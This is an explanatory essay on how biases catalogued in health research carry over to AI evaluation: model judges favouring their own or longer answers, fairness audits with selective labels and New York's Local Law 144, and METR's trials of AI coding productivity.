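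Not every model judge favours its own answers. After adjusting for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. These models are now old, but the results are a reason to measure each judge's bias instead of assuming it is the same for all of them.

Judges also tend to reward longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' data, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after allowing for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. This isn't all bias, because a longer answer may be more complete, and completeness was one of the criteria. Stronger evidence of bias comes from an experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite, in which some judges gave high scores to long answers that researchers had paired with unrelated questions.

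The order of two answers can affect a judge's verdict more than what the answers say. In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Evaluators can remove the advantage of going first by showing each pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie, but with these judges more than half of the comparisons would become ties.

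Human raters share some of the weaknesses of model judges. Frauen and colleagues mention that human raters prefer longer responses, and Arena had to correct for its voters' preference for the answer on the left. Raters also often disagree with each other. When Awuni and colleagues had researchers label 400 pairs, the two whose labels they kept agreed on 66.5% of them. Blinding should help people more than it helps models, since a rater who knows a company's reputation can't apply it to an unnamed answer, but it doesn't remove a preference for length or confident prose.

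### When a model grades itself

Incorporation bias occurs in studies of diagnostic tests when the test's result forms part of the reference standard that researchers judge it against. The Catalogue of Bias gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. In some studies, the PSA result helped determine which men counted as having cancer, which made the test look more sensitive than it was. According to the entry, studies with two or more reference standards also reported odds ratios 60% higher on average, but this figure does not measure incorporation bias, because using several standards is a different fault from including the test in one of them.

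Anthropic's measure of success has a similar weakness, because Claude grades its own conversations. If Claude gave a wrong answer because it had learned something false, the same false information may affect how it grades the conversation.

Suppose Claude grades its own conversations and was right in 80% of them. Half of its mistakes come from false beliefs that it still holds when grading, and half are slips it would notice on a second reading. If it passes every right answer (a sensitivity of 1) and fails only half of the wrong ones (a specificity of 0.5), it will report a success rate of 90%. The size of the error in practice is unknown, because measuring it would require trusted labels for a sample of the same conversations.

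Comparisons between groups of Claude's users are more reliable, because errors that are equally common in both groups only shrink the difference between them. Unequal errors could still create a difference. About a third of conversations fail by this measure, so if Claude wrongly passed an extra 15% of experienced users' failures, that alone would produce a 5-point gap like the one between experienced and newer users. Comparisons with another company's models would be the least reliable, since Claude would be grading its own work against a rival's.

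Seeing a model judge's verdict can also bias the human labels used to check that judge. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases the labels towards it. The judge then looks more accurate than it is, and any correction based on those labels will be too small. Evaluators can prevent this by hiding the verdict until people have finished labelling.

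### When a model judge is good enough

The main argument for model judges is that they are cheaper than human raters. *Causal Judge Evaluation* puts the price of a trusted label at about 16 times that of a judge's score. Ansari and colleagues' study needed more than 13,000 judgments, most of which involved ranking eight answers or conversations, and few research groups could pay doctors to do that.

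Model judges can also be more consistent than people. Crayton's two model raters agreed on 94 of 96 responses, a much higher rate than that of Awuni and colleagues' human raters, who had a harder task. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so their consistency is useful only if evaluators have also checked their accuracy.

Some judges do well on that check. The one in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97. In the study of recommenders, the judge's largest net error for any catalogue was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 28 to 53 for the five alternatives. Awuni and colleagues' panel of older models did badly, matching the human consensus on 57.1% of pairs, when always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%. Ansari and colleagues' doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it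 isn't yet clear which judge in that study ranked them best.

Lee and colleagues calculate how good a judge must be for its grades, once adjusted with the Rogan-Gladen correction, to give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even when the judge can grade unlimited answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers. Arena's voters often disagree, so no judge could match them perfectly, and newer models may do better. Prediction-powered inference does not need as good a judge, because it gives a poor one little weight.

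A model judge is a reasonable choice when experts have checked it on a random sample of answers from every model in the comparison and its errors are similar for each model. Without that check, it can still reveal very large differences. A lead of a few points is not convincing if the judge belongs to the same model family as the winner or if the winner writes longer answers.

### Verdicts on the entries

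Misclassification bias affects scores from human raters and model judges in the same way it affects health studies. Errors that are equally common for two models shrink the measured difference between them, while errors that are more common for one model can exaggerate, hide or reverse it. The remedy used in health studies, measuring error rates in the study's own population, also works here if evaluators measure the rates for each model.

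Insensitive measure bias applies unchanged when a judge is too inaccurate to detect a real difference.

Observer bias affects human raters in the same way as it affects observers in health studies, so hiding the models' names is a sensible precaution. It takes a different form in model judges, which give higher scores to familiar text even when the names are hidden. Evaluators should use judges from model families outside the comparison and show each pair of answers in both orders.

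Incorporation bias applies unchanged when a judge's verdict influences the labels that evaluators use to test the judge. It applies in altered form when a model grades its own answers, because the same errors affect both the answer and the standard, although neither is part of the other. Evaluators then need a standard that doesn't depend on the model, such as expert labels or a program that checks the result.

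## Fairness audits based on past decisions

Evaluators can correct a judge's scores because experts can label any answer a model gave. But when an AI tool helps decide who gets a loan, a job or bail, some of the right answers never become known. A bank that refuses an applicant doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid.

A fairness audit uses records of past decisions to compare how a tool treats different groups, such as men and women. Some audits compare selection rates, the share of each group that the tool recommends. Others compare error rates, such as the share of people rated low-risk who later default. Calculating selection rates requires only the tool's recommendations and each person's group, while calculating error rates also requires outcomes.

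The word "bias" has two meanings here. People who ask for a "bias audit" want to know whether a tool is unfair to a group, while epidemiologists would ask whether the audit itself has a systematic error. Such an error can make a fair tool fail the audit or an unfair one pass.

### When only some patients get the definitive test

The Catalogue of Bias' *Verification bias* entry describes a similar gap in studies of diagnostic tests. The reference standard, the most reliable way to find out who has the disease, is often expensive or risky, so doctors may use it only on patients whose first test was positive, which is called partial verification. In differential verification, patients whose first test was negative get a different reference standard.

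One of the entry's examples is D-dimer, a blood test for clots in the lungs. Patients with a positive result had a lung scan, while those with a negative result had only routine follow-up. Follow-up could miss clots that caused no symptoms, which would make the test look more sensitive than it was.

The entry also gives figures from a meta-analysis of a stool test for bowel cancer. Studies of the test often confirm the diagnosis by colonoscopy only in people who test positive. Sensitivity was 0.70 in studies with this verification bias and 0.36 in studies without it. Specificity was 0.88 with the bias and 0.96 without.

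Partial verification could produce differences of this size. Suppose the true sensitivity is 36% and the true specificity is 96%, and that everyone with a positive result has a colonoscopy but only a quarter of people with a negative result do. Of every 100 people with cancer, the study will include the 36 who tested positive and 16 of the 64 who tested negative, so the sensitivity will appear to be 36 ÷ 52 = 69%. Of every 100 people without cancer, it will include the 4 who tested positive and 24 of the 96 who tested negative, so the specificity will appear to be 24 ÷ 28 = 86%.

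The main remedy is to give the reference test to a random sample of participants. The entry also mentions statistical corrections but includes a caution about using them. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the partial form is also called work-up bias or referral bias. The Catalogue of Bias has a separate entry, partial reference bias, for what appears to be the same error.

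### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Computer scientists call the equivalent problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the example of bail. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial or commit another crime only if the judge releases that person.

Fairness audits of loan decisions have the same problem. In an invented example, a model rates 1,000 applicants in each of two groups as low-risk, and loan officers make the final decision. They approve all 1,000 in group A but refuse 300 in group B because of information that the log doesn't contain.

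| Applicants rated low-risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default if approved | 100 | 100 |
| Refused by officers | 0 | 300 |
| Would have defaulted, among those refused | 0 | 70 |
| Approved | 1,000 | 700 |
| Defaults on record | 100 | 30 |
| Observed default rate | 10% | 4.3% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, since a low-risk rating means a 10% chance of default in each. An auditor who sees only the approved loans might conclude that the model is more accurate for group B. Another might conclude that it is unfair to group B, whose members seem to need a safer profile to earn the same rating. Both would be wrong about the model. They would also miss that the officers refused 230 people in group B who would have repaid, and nobody in group A.

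Weighting could correct the default rate if the officers had relied only on information in the log and had approved some applicants of every kind. Statisticians call the first condition "missing at random", which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a related method in which a model predicts the missing outcomes. In the loan example, a model trained on the approved loans would predict about 13 defaults among the 300 refused applicants, but the true number is 70.

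Risk scores can also lead to differential verification. If a court supervises released defendants more closely when a tool has rated them high-risk, supervisors will detect more of those defendants' offences, and the tool will look more accurate than it is.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

**Random approvals** are the closest equivalent to giving the reference test to a random sample. The bank could use a lottery to approve 60 of the 300 people in group B whom its officers wanted to refuse. About 14 would default. Each of the 60 represents five of the 300, so the estimated number of defaults is 30 + 5 × 14 = 100, or 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. This works if the 60 are chosen purely by chance and get the same loan terms as everyone else. A bank may accept 14 bad loans, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants by lottery.

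Randomising who uses a tool does not remove selective labels. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial that randomised whether a judge in Wisconsin saw a defendant's risk score. The judge still chose between cash bail and release on a signature, so the researchers couldn't observe what would have happened if defendants who got cash bail had been released on a signature.

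Differences in leniency between officers can provide some of the missing outcomes without an experiment. Suppose applicants in group B are assigned to officers at random. Per 1,000 applicants rated low-risk, strict officers approve 700 and record 30 defaults, while lenient officers approve 850 and record 58. The extra 150 approvals therefore produced 28 extra defaults. If approving the remaining 150 applicants added another 28, an officer who approved everyone would record 86 defaults, or 8.6%. This estimate is much closer to the true 10% than the raw figure of 4.3%, but it is still too low because the applicants refused even by lenient officers are the riskiest, and 42 of those 150 would default.

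The method therefore assumes that cases reach officers as if at random, that an officer affects default only by approving or refusing the loan, and that the analyst has chosen the right curve for extending the results beyond the most lenient officer. *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (2017) relies on the first assumption in its study of judges. It measures a judge's leniency by how often the judge releases people without bail, compared with other judges in the region handling the same type of crime.

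Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used this approach on bail decisions in New York City to test whether an algorithm would treat Black and white defendants differently if they were equally likely to offend after release. To complete the comparison, they needed only two more numbers for each group, neither of which the records show: the share of all defendants who would offend if released, and the share who would both offend and be recommended for release. They estimated these by extrapolating across judges. Both a machine learning algorithm and a simpler regression discriminated against Black defendants, although neither had used race in training.

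Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later traced this discrimination to the algorithm's inputs, which can differ between groups even among people who would behave in the same way (*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, 2025). They measured and removed those differences, and the resulting algorithms no longer discriminated by this definition. Correcting for the missing outcomes also made the algorithms' predictions more accurate.

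**Bounds** require no assumption about the refused applicants. If all 300 would have repaid, group B's default rate would be 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%. If all 300 would have defaulted, it would be 33%. The range is 30 points wide because officers refused 30% of the applicants. It includes group A's rate of 10%, so an auditor can't conclude from the records that the two groups' rates differ. Assuming that refused applicants are at least as risky as approved ones would raise the lower limit to 4.3%.

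Even wide bounds can sometimes show that a better algorithm exists than the one in use. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by the gap in selection rates. For some algorithms, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If outcomes are missing at random and every kind of person has some chance of approval, they can estimate the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

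### Groups guessed from names or postcodes

Auditors often don't know which group each person belongs to, because nobody asked or applicants preferred not to answer. They can guess ethnicity from surnames or postcodes, but some guesses will be wrong, which is misclassification of the exposure.

Random mistakes in guessing people's groups make the groups' selection rates look more alike. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B, a ratio of 0.70, and the groups are equally large. If the guesses put 20% of each group in the other, the apparent rates will be 47% and 38%, a ratio of 0.81. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which these mistakes would hide.

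Guessing people's groups from their postcodes can have the opposite effect and make the gap look larger than it is. Suppose half of group B lives in areas where most residents belong to group B, and the tool selects 30% of that half. The other half lives in the same areas as group A, and the tool selects 50% of everyone there. The true selection rates are 40% for group B and 50% for group A, a ratio of 0.80. An auditor who guesses from postcodes will count the second half of group B as members of group A, so the apparent rates will be 30% for group B and 50% for group A, a ratio of 0.60.

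Asking people which group they belong to is better than guessing. If that isn't possible for everyone, auditors can ask a random sample and measure how often the guesses are wrong, separately for people the tool selected and people it rejected. Even self-reported categories are not entirely stable. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, a study of race labels in image datasets, Khan and Fu (2021) point out that racial categories are poorly defined and differ between places and periods.

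Missing demographic labels can also change what an auditor recommends. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) studied audits that compare several ways of making a system fairer and recommend one. Recommendations can vary from run to run even with complete data, so the paper compared the effect of losing labels with this variation. The effect seems to have been larger than the variation only for methods that adjust decision thresholds. The paper proposes nine items for auditors to disclose so that readers can tell harm to a group from noise in the audit.

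### Adjustments that hide or create a gap

Even with perfect labels and outcomes, auditors have to decide which differences between groups to adjust for. Adjustment usually removes confounding, but it can mislead if discrimination has affected the variable being adjusted for.

Suppose a company has 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group are strong performers. Managers have given senior jobs to 150 men, including all 100 strong performers, but to only 50 women, all of them strong performers. The company is choosing between two tools to shortlist people for promotion. Tool 1 uses only job grade and shortlists 60% of senior staff and 20% of junior staff. Tool 2 uses only performance and shortlists 80% of strong performers and 20% of the others.

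| Share shortlisted | Tool 1: men | Tool 1: women | Tool 2: men | Tool 2: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Junior staff | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| All staff | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Adjusting for job grade gives the wrong impression of both tools. Tool 1 appears to treat men and women equally, although it passes on the managers' discrimination and shortlists far fewer women. Tool 2 appears to favour women by 20 points in each grade, although it treats equally strong men and women alike. Sex and performance both influence job grade, which makes grade a collider, like hospital admission.

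People disagree about which adjustments are legitimate. Some argue that auditors should adjust for anything an employer may properly consider, such as experience or job grade, because the employer isn't responsible for inequalities that arose elsewhere. Others object that auditors would then use the effects of earlier discrimination to excuse later discrimination. If managers kept a woman out of senior jobs, she will lack senior experience, and auditors who adjust for experience will treat her lower chance of promotion as fair.

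American employment law combines parts of both views, because it takes the unadjusted gap into account but lets the employer try to justify it. As Liu and colleagues explain, a selection procedure that puts one group at a disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer shows that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, it is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

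The New York bail studies instead compared people who would behave the same way after release. This avoids having to agree on a list of acceptable variables, but the recorded outcome may itself reflect discrimination. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, recorded offences will overstate how differently Black and white people behave.

Part of the disagreement is about the estimand, the quantity the audit is meant to estimate. Auditors should compare people in the same grade if they want to know whether Tool 1 adds to existing unfairness, but not if they want to know how the company's whole process treats women. Publishing both results with a causal diagram would make clear which question each one addresses, but auditors can't determine from data how far an employer should be held responsible for earlier discrimination.

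Unadjusted figures can also hide a problem. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those who found jobs, so their hiring rate was about 93% of men's, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the ratio of the two sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs. These ratios cover only shortlisting, while the overall figures cover the whole process, which may explain some of the contrast. The type of job people apply for may also reflect earlier discrimination, so gaps within job types need the same care as gaps within grades.

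### New York City's Local Law 144

*Applied and Filtered* says that an audit under New York City's Local Law 144 would have missed those gaps. The law bans employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

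The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex and racial group and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of harm to a group, though they call the rule only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The ratios don't depend on how well anyone would have done the job, so selective labels don't affect them, and the auditor can't use them to tell whether the tool picks good employees.

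In the first count of published audits, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 with audit reports and 13 with the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether a tool is covered. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer could therefore decide that its tool is not covered because it is only one factor among several.

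This discretion could cause reporting bias. An employer whose audit looks bad can stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it, and publish nothing. The published audits may therefore make the tools in use look better than they are, but nobody can measure the difference without the missing results.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected every audit its researchers could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for civil rights.

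At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier count, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8. That count had 386 ratios from 13 different reports, or about 30 per report, so many reports could include a low ratio even if only 4% of all ratios were low. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

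The data behind the audits were often poor. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit may contain little or nothing about the employer that published it. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't show anything about the tool. For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to count how many in each group scored above the median, but an employer may invite only the top few to interview.

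In 83% of the audits, information about race or sex was missing for some applicants. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds similar to those for refused loans. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were successful, and x applicants have no recorded group, its selection rate lies in this range:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

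Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants recorded as belonging to one group and 50% of the most selected group, while another 50 applicants have no recorded group. The reported impact ratio for the first group is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. If all 50 unrecorded applicants belonged to the first group, its selection rate could range from 40 ÷ 150 = 27%, if the tool rejected them all, to 90 ÷ 150 = 60%, if it selected them all. Dividing by the same 50% gives ratios from 0.53 to 1.2.

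By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. These percentages show how many results the missing data could overturn and don't estimate how many tools are unfair.

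The city did little to check the audits. DLA Piper reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. A low number of complaints was therefore no evidence that employers were obeying the law.

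The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement under a new commissioner with more money and staff, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

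### The Catalogue's entry on racial bias

The Catalogue of Bias entry *Racial bias* is unusual because it defines a bias by its cause. It covers distortions of health research caused by conscious or unconscious prejudice about race or ethnicity, in individuals or institutions. The prejudice can affect any stage of a study, from planning to publication.

Many of the entry's examples concern who takes part in research. In a review of trials that led to US cancer drug approvals, over a third did not report race. In those that did, Black patients' share of participants was 22% of what their cancer rates would predict, and the figure for Hispanic patients was 44%. In a review of research on mental health around childbirth during the pandemic, white participants made up more than 80% of the sample in 13 studies, about half of those reviewed. An article version of the entry, *Catalogue of bias*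 (2024), connects under-representation with sampling bias, and the use of methods not validated for diverse populations with measurement bias.

A widely used American algorithm predicted patients' healthcare costs instead of how ill they were. Black patients often received poorer care than white patients with similar health problems, so cost was a misleading measure of need. An auditor who compared patients with equal costs might have found nothing wrong, because discrimination had already affected the costs. The auditor would need to compare equally ill patients.

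This example involves both meanings of "bias". The algorithm was unfair, but that did not make the study that exposed it biased. It could produce unfair results even if its developers had no prejudice, because choosing the wrong outcome was enough.

To prevent this bias, the entry recommends diverse research teams, inclusive recruitment, protocols that specify the analysis in advance and measures validated for different populations. It also warns against treating race as a biological fact. Auditors can follow that advice and still record race, which they need to check whether a tool treats racial groups differently.

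### Verdicts on the entries

Verification bias carries over in altered form. Selective labels resemble partial verification, except that a decision rather than a test result determines whose outcome is known, and the missing outcome may never have occurred. A doctor can examine an untested patient later, but a bank can observe repayment only if it makes the loan. Random approvals are the best remedy where they are acceptable. Otherwise, auditors can use differences in leniency between decision-makers or report bounds. Partial reference bias also carries over in altered form. Differential verification carries over unchanged when a tool's rating affects how closely officials look for the outcome.

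Misclassification bias applies unchanged when auditors guess people's groups, and the guesses can hide a disparity or exaggerate it.

Collider bias also carries over unchanged from health studies. It arises when auditors adjust for a variable that both discrimination and ability have influenced. A causal diagram helps them find such variables before they choose what to adjust for.

Audits under Local Law 144 are subject to the same reporting bias as health studies, because employers can often avoid publishing a bad result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to send every audit to a public register. This would help only if the law also gave employers less freedom to decide which tools it covers.

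Racial bias can also affect audits of AI tools, but the Catalogue's definition has to be altered to cover them because it is limited to health research and requires prejudice. An audit can go wrong in the same ways if it leaves out groups or measures need poorly, even when the auditors have no prejudice. Auditors need complete group labels and an outcome that past discrimination has not distorted.

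## Randomised trials of AI tools and the records used in their place

Granting loans by lottery can reveal outcomes that past decisions would have hidden. Researchers can also use random assignment to measure how much an AI tool helps the people who use it. Randomisation prevents confounding by indication, but it doesn't control who joins a trial, which tasks they bring, whether they finish those tasks or how accurately they report their time. METR's research on how much AI speeds up programmers has run into all of these problems.

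### A slowdown in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial worked on large public software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none.

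The developers completed 246 tasks, which took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the result is weak evidence about current tools.

Randomisation still leaves chance differences between groups. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts, and in the raw data they took 34% longer. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

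log(time) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The percentage effect is e^β − 1, so +19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Adjusting for the forecasts is safe because developers made them before the random assignment, so the assignment could not have influenced them.

Becker and colleagues cite other trials that had found AI helped, including one in which developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster and another in which AI raised output by 26%. But AI can increase measures such as the number of code changes without developers getting more done, for example if they split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided most of this problem by fixing the list of tasks before assigning them. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found that 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised, varied widely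 in design.

### What the developers remembered

Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut them by 20%, although the tasks had taken longer with AI.

The Catalogue of Bias entry *Recall bias* covers errors that arise when people differ in how accurately or completely they remember the past. Existing beliefs can influence these memories. One of the entry's examples involves the fraudulent claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Parents whose children were diagnosed with autism after the claim was publicised were more likely to recall the condition starting soon after vaccination than parents whose children were diagnosed before then.

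The developers' estimates were close to their forecasts, which suggests that they too relied on their expectations. Even with a perfect memory, a developer who used AI could not have known how long the same task would have taken without it, because each developer did a task only once. The Catalogue's main remedy, collecting information as events happen, would accurately measure the time spent but not the time saved.

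Surveys ask people to make the same judgment. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had written two of those questions to be roughly equivalent, yet the answers differed noticeably. This is a sign of response bias, which is systematic inaccuracy in how people answer questions. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may be unusual. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

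### The follow-up trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the data did not reliably show how much AI was helping.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
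|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, and their absence may account for some of the large apparent change between the first trial and the returning developers' result.

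The main problem in METR (2026) was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. This volunteer bias probably excluded those who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals.

Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. The share of tasks withheld is unknown. The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

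This is selection before randomisation. Unlike the doctor who looks at the allocation list, the developers didn't know which condition each task would get, so both groups lost the same kinds of task. The comparison is still fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but it can be wrong for their work as a whole:

error = share of tasks withheld × (effect on submitted tasks − effect on withheld tasks)

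Suppose all tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 5% for submitted tasks and 50% for withheld ones. If developers withhold a fifth of their tasks, the true average reduction is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. The trial's estimate will be 5%, which is 9 percentage points too low.

### Unfinished tasks

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. According to the Catalogue of Bias entry *Attrition bias*, unequal losses from the groups in a trial can distort its results. The entry cites a rule of thumb that losing under 5% of participants causes little bias and losing over 20% is a serious threat, though it includes the caveat that even small losses can matter. In a review it describes of 160 trials, which had lost an average of 6% of their participants, up to a third of the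 trials would no longer have had a significant result, depending on what the reviewers assumed had happened to those people.

Suppose each group in a programming trial has ten tasks. Without AI, eight would take two hours each and two would take ten hours each, an average of 3.6 hours. AI cuts the time for every task by a quarter, so the average with AI is 2.7 hours. If developers give up on the two long tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to two hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 35% longer.

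Adjusting for forecast times would correct this if developers could predict which tasks would take a long time. In the first trial, the correlation between forecast and actual times was only about 0.6. Developers in that trial also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard.

Attrition probably had little effect on the first trial's result. Apart from the tasks they dropped deliberately, developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and developers who finished every task were slowed by a similar amount (21%). For the second trial, METR thought unfinished tasks were a smaller problem than refusals and withheld tasks. The Catalogue recommends checking whether a result would survive the worst plausible outcomes for the missing participants. This check is harder here because an unfinished task has no maximum length, so the researchers would have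 to choose a limit.

A developer who won't work without AI is also not following the trial's instructions. The Catalogue of Bias entry *Adherence bias*, which replaced the *Compliance bias* entry in July 2023, shows how much people who follow instructions can differ from those who don't. In a trial of the heart drug clofibrate, 15% of patients who took at least 80% of their doses died within five years, compared with 25% of those who took fewer. In the placebo group, the figures were 15% and 28%. Since a placebo does not prevent heart disease, the gap must come mostly from other differences between the two kinds of patient rather than from the drug.

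The remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it. METR similarly compared tasks by whether AI was allowed, so its result is the effect of allowing AI, not of using it. In the first trial's screen recordings, developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of 54 where it wasn't. Regrouping the tasks by actual use would have brought back confounding by indication, because developers use AI where they expect it to help. Intention-to-treat analysis can't help with unfinished tasks, because they have no completion time to compare.

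### Timing work done by agents

In the first trial, developers' reports of their time were accurate enough. The slowdown for the same tasks was 24% when calculated from the reports and 25% when calculated from the recordings. By the second trial, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they did other work while the agent ran.

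If a developer runs two agents at once for an hour and reports an hour for each task, the data will show two hours of work instead of one. This can happen only when AI is allowed, so the error is differential, and it makes AI look less useful. Counting only the minutes spent typing instructions would make AI look more useful. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, which a comparison of times does not measure.

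### How firm is the lower bound?

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers, because developers' reports suggest that the missing people and tasks were those with the highest expected time savings. The argument also assumes that expected savings are a guide to real ones, which is less certain, because the developers in the first trial expected AI to save time and it didn't. They may still have been able to tell which tasks AI would help with most, even if they were too optimistic about all of them.

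A blogger who goes by TFD checked this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), and estimated that AI cut task times by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. This supports METR's argument only weakly, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold after finding that it gave a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty.

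TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing data by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the sample. The developer who gained most had an estimated time reduction of 25%, and averaging the observed and assumed effects gave an overall reduction of 20%. TFD stresses that this estimate does not correct for selection and is not a best guess. It isn't an upper limit either, since the savings on tasks like the one that would take two hours instead of 20 could be much larger than any average in the sample.

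METR is probably right about the direction of the error, but "lower bound" refers only to selection. Chance or a drop in the quality of work done with AI could still have made the estimates too favourable to AI. METR calls the data very weak evidence of how much the benefit of AI has grown.

### Estimates from transcripts

Transcripts of people working with AI are much cheaper to collect than trial data, and nobody has to work without the tool. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It used a model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work without AI, then divided this by the time each person spent with Claude Code. It measured that time by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. The resulting estimates of time savings ranged from a factor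 of about 1.5 to a factor of 13.

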